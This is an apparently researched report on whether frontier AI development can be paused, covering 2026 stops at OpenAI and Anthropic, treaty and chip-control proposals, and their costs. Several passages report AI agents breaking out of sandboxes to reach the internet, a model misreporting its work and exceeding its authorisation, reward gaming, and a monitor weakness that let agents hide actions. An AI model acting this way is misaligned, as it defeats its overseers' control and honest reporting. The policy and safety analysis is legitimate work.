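The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model out of use within hours under existing law. The order worked quickly because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Officials could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way. The order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, although some of its staff losing access may have slowed that work.

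### OpenAI's stops from July to October

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code on its research computers or using tools there that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then decided case by case which work could restart.

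OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. The company's largest planned RL run remained paused for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued (Fortune, 2026).

On 7 August OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, and that it would delay parts of the model's development. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of what it might do in a cyberattack. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed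 the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. By then it had concluded that Astra was indeed at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model on 3 September.

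The new defences failed on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's broadest pause followed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools.

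During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

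The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

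In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards. OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November.

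InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had stopped an earlier model because it behaved badly, but it did not treat Astra's greater capability as a reason to stop, although it did tighten its monitoring and filters.

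### Anthropic's stops

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly stopped running its own.

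Anthropic also paused its use of higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a practice task and the rule for scoring it. By Anthropic's own account, it did not stop all training, although Nolan (2026) described the move in Fortune as a pause in the training of unreleased models. By 31 August, most of the RL work had resumed with a new program monitoring for escape attempts, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review or a better version of that program.

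Anthropic restarted outside evaluations after asking testers to accept a set of rules. Testers must normally disconnect the test system from the internet, state in the prompt what the model may and may not access, and watch the model while it works.

The company had made other stops earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than they could vet them. They found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and fixed each of those before reinstating it. Separately, around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams paused most new features.

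A later Anthropic experiment suggests why faulty environments matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that could be solved by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its restricted system and attack other computers, and it would give advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. If this result holds up, pausing a small part of training can remove a disproportionate share of the danger. But Anthropic had already cleaned up faulty environments in the spring, and its models still broke into real systems.

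| Who decided | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, June | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models | Unspecified national security concern | A couple of weeks | The government let access resume |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | Smaller runs, evaluations, products | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
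| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | As above | As above | More than two weeks, until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Use of released models | Models' intrusions during tests | About a month at most | New rules for testers |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Other training | As above | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | New monitoring; case-by-case review |
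| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its most capable models | Public services | An agent's escape to the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Break-out tests and repairs |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Failure to stay within its instructions | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |

### How much the stops prove

Some AI development can be paused, so the claim that nobody can pause AI is false if taken literally. OpenAI halted its largest planned RL run while continuing other work, then restarted the run when it chose. A regulator with the right powers could order such a pause, and the June directive shows that a company may comply within hours.

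A defender of the inevitability claim can fairly reply that these stops were repairs, and that an airline that grounds its planes to replace a faulty part has not shown it could give up flying. Each company stopped because its own systems were misbehaving, which threatened the company as well as the public, and each decided for itself when the problem was fixed. The stops also cost much less than a long pause would. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That estimate excludes the cost of delayed research, which OpenAI called great without giving a figure.

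The stops met several of the conditions that helped earlier pauses succeed. In each case, one organisation controlled the work, knew exactly what to switch off, and had a clear idea of what would allow a restart. A pause lasting years would not automatically have any of these advantages. None of the stops bound a competitor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses overlapped in the summer, but each company was responding to its own incidents, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

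The pauses also fell short of what the 2023 signatories meant by "public and verifiable". OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it was over, and nearly everything outsiders know about what stopped comes from the companies. tbreak quotes Gina Neff, who heads a technology policy centre at the University of Cambridge, describing OpenAI's August announcement as "the case for safety by press release". She asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight. Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this", but thought the details and follow-through would matter.

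### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, included a promise to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic rewrote the policy that month and dropped the promise, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

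The new position resembles the surgical pause proposed in 2023. If the two leading companies are close together, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to stop, however dangerous the models become. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly in this situation now.

Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence for the argument from competition. A company that took the risks seriously enough to make the promise decided that it could not keep it alone. Six months later it paused some training, though no such promise required it to. The two decisions are consistent, because going without certain training environments for a few weeks would not let a rival take the lead, whereas an indefinite halt might. They suggest that companies will pause voluntarily when the pause is short and the fault is their own, and that a longer pause would need either a comfortable lead or some assurance about competitors.

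### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing. The first is a company choosing safety over speed when they conflict. The second is industry-wide arrangements that keep companies from racing to cut corners, which Anthropic thinks need government involvement and verification. It wanted the industry to adopt a lawful mechanism of this second kind as soon as possible. Lawfulness matters because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may be breaking competition law.

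Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had by then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of development. SmarterX, which produces an AI podcast, reports more than 1,300 signatories. Unlike the 2023 letter, which came largely from people outside the leading laboratories, this one had support among the people whose work a slowdown would affect.

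OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved in the same direction. After the August pause he wrote, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress."

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

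Evaluation, the only step that drew firm commitments, does not itself slow anyone down. An evaluator may find a reason to stop, but someone else has to act on it. Amodei's other two steps need the cooperation of his competitors and at least two governments, and not all of them were willing. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing a delay of Meta's own model as evidence that companies could manage such decisions themselves.

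Sacks had made a similar point to Amodei, and the summer's events partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic did stop work without asking anyone. But those events do not resolve Amodei's concern about what happens to a company that keeps moving slowly while its competitors move faster.

Trump had rejected the idea within days. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but does not commit the companies to a slower pace. China responded through diplomacy. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

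### Did the stops affect measured capability?

OpenAI's two clearest pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so even if all progress had stopped for 25 days, the score would be about one point lower. METR's time horizon would be about 13 per cent shorter, assuming it doubles every four months, but a correction METR made earlier in the year changed some results by more than that. A pause of this length would therefore be very hard to see in either measure.

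Progress continued during the pauses because OpenAI kept running smaller experiments and its competitors kept working. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly above the trend. But much of the work on Astra probably came before the summer, so its score is a poor test of the pauses' effect.

GPT-6.2 Astra was released after both pauses. InfoCity reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On a science test it gained 9 per cent. These results rule out a visible stall, but they cannot show how good the model would have been if OpenAI had not paused, and they cannot be converted into points on Epoch's index.

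OpenAI's added safeguards may delay it by about as much as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If that overhead applied to all the compute behind a frontier model, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less useful work. With effective compute doubling every 3.1 months, this would be a one-time delay of about 25 days. The actual delay is probably shorter, since OpenAI does not monitor everything and the overhead varies by type of work.

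A six-month halt by every leading developer would leave Epoch's index about seven points lower than it would otherwise be, enough to appear as a flat stretch in the data. But the longest halt to training in 2026 lasted only weeks.

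## What would have to be controlled to pause frontier AI?

The stops of 2026 were simple to carry out because each company was pausing work on computers it controlled. To pause every frontier developer, governments would need to control something that all developers depend on. AI development takes researchers, methods, data, electricity and chips. Methods spread through papers and conversation, and data is easy to copy. Advanced chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make, so the most detailed plans for a pause focus on them.

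*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists training, inference, and post-training (the further training that developers give a model after pretraining) as activities that authorities may need to restrict. If nobody has trained a dangerous model yet, limits on training may be enough. If somebody has, authorities also need to control who runs it and for what purpose.

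### The chip supply chain

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI had probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Using the same methods, a secret project with 10,000 such chips would need about four years to do as much computing, and one with 1,000 would need about 40 years.

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, and the most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these EUV machines, and it buys their mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. In *building the pause button*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, puts the price of a lithography machine at $200 million. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three Berkeley professors point out that an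 EUV machine would be hard to smuggle because it travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make nearly all of it.

| Needed for AI chips | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), Siltronic (Germany) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) only |
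| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) only |
| Manufacture of the leading chips | Mostly TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

China is trying to build its own supply chain, but the Institute for Progress estimates that China's output of AI chips will be only 1 to 2 per cent of US production in 2026. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, does not plan to match Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, before the end of 2027. Fithian said China had come closest to making every part at home because export controls had cut it off from foreign suppliers, but it still needed components from abroad.

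CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that even American companies cannot buy as many chips as they want, because old and new designs compete for the same limited manufacturing capacity. A few manufacturers therefore already decide how fast the world's computing power can grow, and the governments that regulate them could influence that decision. The Dutch government requires permits for exports of EUV machines, and PauseAI reports that the machines have remote kill switches, intended mainly for use if Taiwan is invaded.

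These measures give governments much more power over new chips than over the millions already in data centres. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition joined by other states and be the first members of its governing council.

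The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 100 times as much compute as the ban would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would prohibit another run like it. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will let developers do more with each FLOP. The parties could change the limits later.

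To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Its intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Owners would then have to move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. The coalition would track new chips from the factory so that nobody could divert them.

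Outside the monitored centres, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a cluster achieves half of that in practice, 16 chips perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second, and the times needed to reach the two thresholds are

10^22 / (8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks

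10^24 / (8 × 10^15) ≈ 125 million seconds, or four years

An unmonitored group could therefore train small models freely but would need years to reach the banned scale.

In the monitored centres, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of work.

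The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people defeat the monitoring, because algorithmic progress could continue under a cap on compute. The coalition would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers.

Restricting research is the hardest part of the treaty to defend. A method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital and a secret superintelligence project equally, and officials would have to decide which papers to forbid. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would be narrow, though they accept that the rules might later expand to more kinds of AI research. Governments have some experience restricting knowledge, such as nuclear weapon designs, but far more people work on machine learning than on nuclear weapons, and most machine learning researchers publish their results.

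People could keep using today's AI, and chips in monitored centres could keep running it. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful future systems, end the United States' lead, harm industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. A reader who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, or expects developers to solve the safety problems in time, could reasonably reject the treaty.

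Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but say the political will does not exist. Much of the treaty depends more on people than on new technology. Inspectors can visit data centres now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The United States could introduce these checks within about a year to support its export controls, and the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

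### The Compute Pause Button

MIRI's treaty would initially depend heavily on inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the 2025 paper that proposed the Compute Pause Button, proposes relying more on hardware. The plan, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven colleagues, one of them from PauseAI, combines three groups of controls.

- Technical controls on the chips could count operations and stop at a limit, require a regular licence, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or run only approved models. A fixed group would prevent an owner from combining many small purchases into one large cluster.
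- Tracing would include a world register of chips, records of each change of owner, and checks on the identity of buyers.
- Regulation would include export controls and production quotas, and would give officials the legal power to use the other controls.

The paper compares enforcement to income tax. Employers withhold tax before workers receive their pay, and auditors look for underpayment afterwards. Similarly, a chip could enforce its own limit, and auditors could check records for training that evaded it.

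The paper mentions limits of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, which are common in regulatory proposals. A cluster of that speed could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, so a speed limit alone would not enforce the training limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a looser cap of 10^27 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 116 days.

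| Rule | Training compute | Compared with a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, approval needed | Above 10^22 FLOP | 10,000 times smaller |
| MIRI treaty, ban | Above 10^24 FLOP | 100 times smaller |
| Figure cited for the Compute Pause Button | Above 10^25 FLOP | 10 times smaller |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10 times larger |

Under the Compute Pause Button, developers could still train models below the limit and run existing ones, unless officials used the chips' locks to block particular models. An expert panel would lower the limit when tests showed that developers could reach the same performance with less compute.

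*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) shows how the licences might work. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to a licensing authority. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key built permanently into its circuits. The random number is 128 binary digits long, so even after trillions of licences, there is a negligible chance that an old one would fit a new number. In the paper's example, each chip contains about 1,000 blocks, and every block needs a new licence twice a day. The authority could pause a data centre by declining to renew its licences.

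The cryptography is standard, but the chips exist only as a design. A licence does not show what a chip is doing, so the authority would need other evidence to stop training without stopping inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitors can currently tell the two apart by their patterns of computation, but that these patterns may become more alike. A more ambitious architecture, FlexHEG, is meant to let an owner prove that a chip did not perform certain operations, but it is also at an early design stage.

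Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware, but argue that this is a reason to start building them now. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risk, is more pessimistic. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he says the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not exist today.

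Controls built into new chips also don't cover old ones. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3x a year. If it kept growing at that rate and every new chip had the controls, controlled chips would make up 70 per cent of the total after one year and 91 per cent after two. The remaining 9 per cent would be today's entire stock, which somebody would still have to guard.

Regulatory controls are the most advanced. The United States requires licences to sell AI chips to companies from China and other restricted countries. Minval Politika's *США ужесточают экспорт микрочипов в страны повышенного риска* reports, citing TechCrunch, that in November 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing to require licences for shipments to data centres anywhere that could rent computing power to such companies. American officials suspect that one buyer, Megaspeed, had acquired thousands of Nvidia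 chips for that purpose. Export licences are therefore a working legal tool, but the Megaspeed case suggests that officials do not always know who is using exported chips.

### Replacing training chips with inference-only chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Under this pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Developers would stop training new frontier models for perhaps ten years, while everyone else kept using approved ones.

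An inference-only chip relies on the differences between inference and training. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards to find how each weight should change. Training also requires storing the new weights and sharing the changes among thousands of chips. An inference-only chip could not do some of this efficiently. In the extreme case, the manufacturer would build one model's weights into the circuits, where nobody could alter them.

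Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the chips could also refuse to run models that had not passed safety standards. He added that neither people nor AI systems could use the chips to train successors to those systems.

Some chips specialised for inference already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as examples, but warns that owners could probably use some inference chips for training without much effort. Manufacturers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training and expect determined attempts to get round the restriction. The paper rates this approach as moderately feasible and expects it to take one to four years.

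Because of that delay, if factories stopped making training chips immediately, the world would have few new AI chips of any kind until the replacements were ready. If factories instead kept making training chips for another two years and the stock kept growing at 3.3x a year, there would be almost eleven times as many to register and guard.

During the changeover, governments would have to find nearly all existing training chips and confirm that nobody was using them for frontier training. Fithian expects business records to help a great deal, because a company that spends $10 million on computers normally reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. He accepts that the technical tools for checking what chips do are still in development, but thinks the scale of frontier training makes the task easier. An evader would have to disguise months of training in a huge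 data centre. As the inference-only chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones.

The Berkeley professors also propose scientific preserves, which are internationally governed centres where researchers could use training chips for declared projects. Some academic and medical research would continue there, but somebody would have to choose the projects, and scientists without access would be worse off than they are today.

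Their opinion article does not call for a ban on research into training methods, the most intrusive part of MIRI's treaty. The pause may be shorter as a result. They say its length would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and that cheating would become easier to hide. Whether to limit research or accept a shorter pause is one of the main differences between the two designs.

A pause on training would still allow inference-time scaling, which *Beyond Training* (2026) argues can bring smaller models up to frontier level. Inference-only chips would suit this work well, so the best existing model might become considerably more useful even though nobody could train a better one. That improvement would be welcome if the main worry were an unpredictable new model, but not if existing models could already do serious harm when given enough computing power.

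### The economic cost

The mere prospect of a slowdown lowered share prices. On the Monday after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that a pause would not slow the industry's growth much, because companies could keep selling access to current models.

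The proposal for a hardwired pause includes the same argument, that most of the near-term benefit of AI comes from inference, and it would allow inference to grow. A pause might even make inference cheaper, because a chip built for one model is a poor investment when a better model arrives every few months but a much better investment if the model will stay in use for ten years.

AI companies have made spending commitments that assume they will keep growing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, so those agreements equal roughly eleven years of sales at that rate. Although the payments are spread over many years and sales have been growing fast, the company would find them much harder to make without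 new models. Current customers would keep paying, but investors, lenders and chipmakers could still lose heavily.

Developers that already had approved models would also be protected from new competitors. The Berkeley professors acknowledge that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Nvidia would have to change its products but could do well from selling the replacements.

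The largest loss from a pause would be the benefits that better AI would have brought, which would be hard to see because they never happened. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* mentions faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Exempting specialised systems would preserve some of these benefits. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, proposes exempting narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

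### The surveillance objection

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell inference, and he wanted them to use the time to make existing models more reliable and secure. He said he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

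Hodak's objection is strongest if a pause has to stop everyone from training dangerous models, no matter how small their computers are. Computers are everywhere, and as methods improve, a given capability will need fewer of them. Officials might then have to inspect ever more ordinary machines, and governments rarely give up inspection powers.

This objection applies most strongly to MIRI's treaty. Its limit of 16 chips would affect many universities and small companies, and its research restrictions would require officials to investigate what scientists are thinking about. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think uncontrolled AI development creates more, since governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and repression.

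The objection is weaker against a pause that covers only the largest training runs, as Hendrycks proposed. Officials can watch a few hundred large data centres without reading anyone's messages, much as nuclear inspectors watch reactors. The Berkeley professors concede that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on one computer, but their plan does not depend on catching that person. Inference-only chips could also reduce the need for surveillance over time, because officials would not have to check for frontier training on chips that were practically unable to do it.

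If chips ran only approved models, whoever approved the models would have great power over which AI people could use. A government could reject a model for political reasons while claiming that it was unsafe. Chips that are bad at training but run any model would avoid this problem, although they would also run dangerous models that already exist.

### Banning new data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a much simpler control, a moratorium on new AI data centres in the United States. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act has not become law, and they will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

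Much of the support for such a ban has little to do with frontier training. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled AI after the Hugging Face attack. Sun credits Sanders with doing perhaps more than anyone to persuade the left that the danger was real.

The ban would be easy to enforce, because officials can see construction sites and builders already need permits. It would also affect a great deal of business. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts more than 3,000 data centres planned or under construction in the United States.

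However, the ban is a poorly targeted way to pause frontier AI. OpenAI could train its next model in the data centre where it trained Astra. Companies could also replace old chips with faster ones in their existing buildings, or build abroad. The ban would also limit inference, which MIRI, Hendrycks and the Berkeley researchers all want to allow. A shortage of data centres would eventually slow training, but companies might well cut services to customers before cutting work on the next model.

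In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call broad bans on data centres poorly reasoned. If a slowdown became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Beyond that point, they would have the government give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

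AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another stopgap. The US government could order a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, including those that companies use only in-house, and enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. This would limit training directly while letting companies keep earning money from their chips. It would need no new hardware, but officials would have to check what companies were doing inside their data centres, whereas they could enforce a limit on the number of data centres by counting buildings.

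## Does continued growth wear a pause down?

Officials who monitor large data centres can stop frontier training only while it needs those facilities. As methods improve, training the same model takes fewer chips. A defender of the inevitability claim can therefore accept that governments could pause AI today and still argue that growth will make a pause fail. Growth might leave governments unable to impose a pause later, weaken a pause once it began, or cause a dangerous jump when it ended.

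### Growth before a pause

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so some years from now. He assumes they would use something like MIRI's draft treaty, with a cap on training compute, monitored data centres and limits on research. Their aim would be to stop anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, by which he means one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help people build such a model, or be modified to do either. A model that automated AI research could therefore count as dangerous even if it had never harmed anyone.

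Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and inference scaling | Training spread across many small clusters; failed limits on research | None |
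| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing AI that can run without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

All five pathways in the first column involve ideas or software, which people can copy with almost no effort. Once researchers around the world know a better training method, inspectors have no way to take it back, even if they can find hidden chips and move them to monitored data centres.

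Training is also much easier to control than inference. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If somebody trained a dangerous model, officials would have to monitor even small clusters. They could not rely on deleting the model, because the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. An AI that could copy itself to new servers would be even harder to remove. Peter Barnett cites a report by RAND, an American think tank, on measures as extreme as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail.

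Some pathways make others worse. A few thousand hidden chips, which matter little while a dangerous model needs 100,000, become important once it needs only 1,000. Governments that expect a worldwide ban might also stockpile chips beforehand, so a long public negotiation could make the eventual pause harder to enforce.

Growth creates political pressure both against a pause and for one. As businesses, armies and ordinary users come to depend on AI, they will seem to have more to lose from stopping its development, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. But faster progress has also alarmed people. In 2023 no leading developer agreed to a six-month pause, but by September 2026 the heads of several publicly supported a slowdown. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that job losses and malicious uses of AI could reduce public support for its development. Governments may therefore become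 more willing to pause AI as it becomes harder for them to do so.

Peter Barnett says he cannot identify a clear point of no return on any of the pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise a threshold only after they have passed it, so he concludes that they should act early. His uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it weakens both the claim that this year is the last chance and the claim that it is already too late.

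Some people who favour a pause would rather wait, because more capable AI could help with safety research once the pause began. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which is a bad sign for that plan. Supporters of an early pause also argue that governments cannot stop development exactly when it becomes necessary, and that a first pause would make a second one easier. Whether a second pause would be easier depends on how the first one goes. The Covid-19 lockdowns may have left many people less willing to accept another lockdown, and an AI pause with no visible benefit could have the same effect.

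### How long a compute cap would last

Suppose that when a pause begins, a dangerous model takes C FLOP to train, and that the largest training run anyone could carry out without inspectors noticing is U FLOP. Let R be the ratio C/U. If better algorithms divide the compute needed by a factor of a each year, then after t years the dangerous model takes C/a^t. The cap fails when this has fallen to U:

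C / a^t = U, so a^t = R and t = ln R / ln a

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of yearly algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x, a wider range than in the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected. The table gives the number of years until the cap fails.

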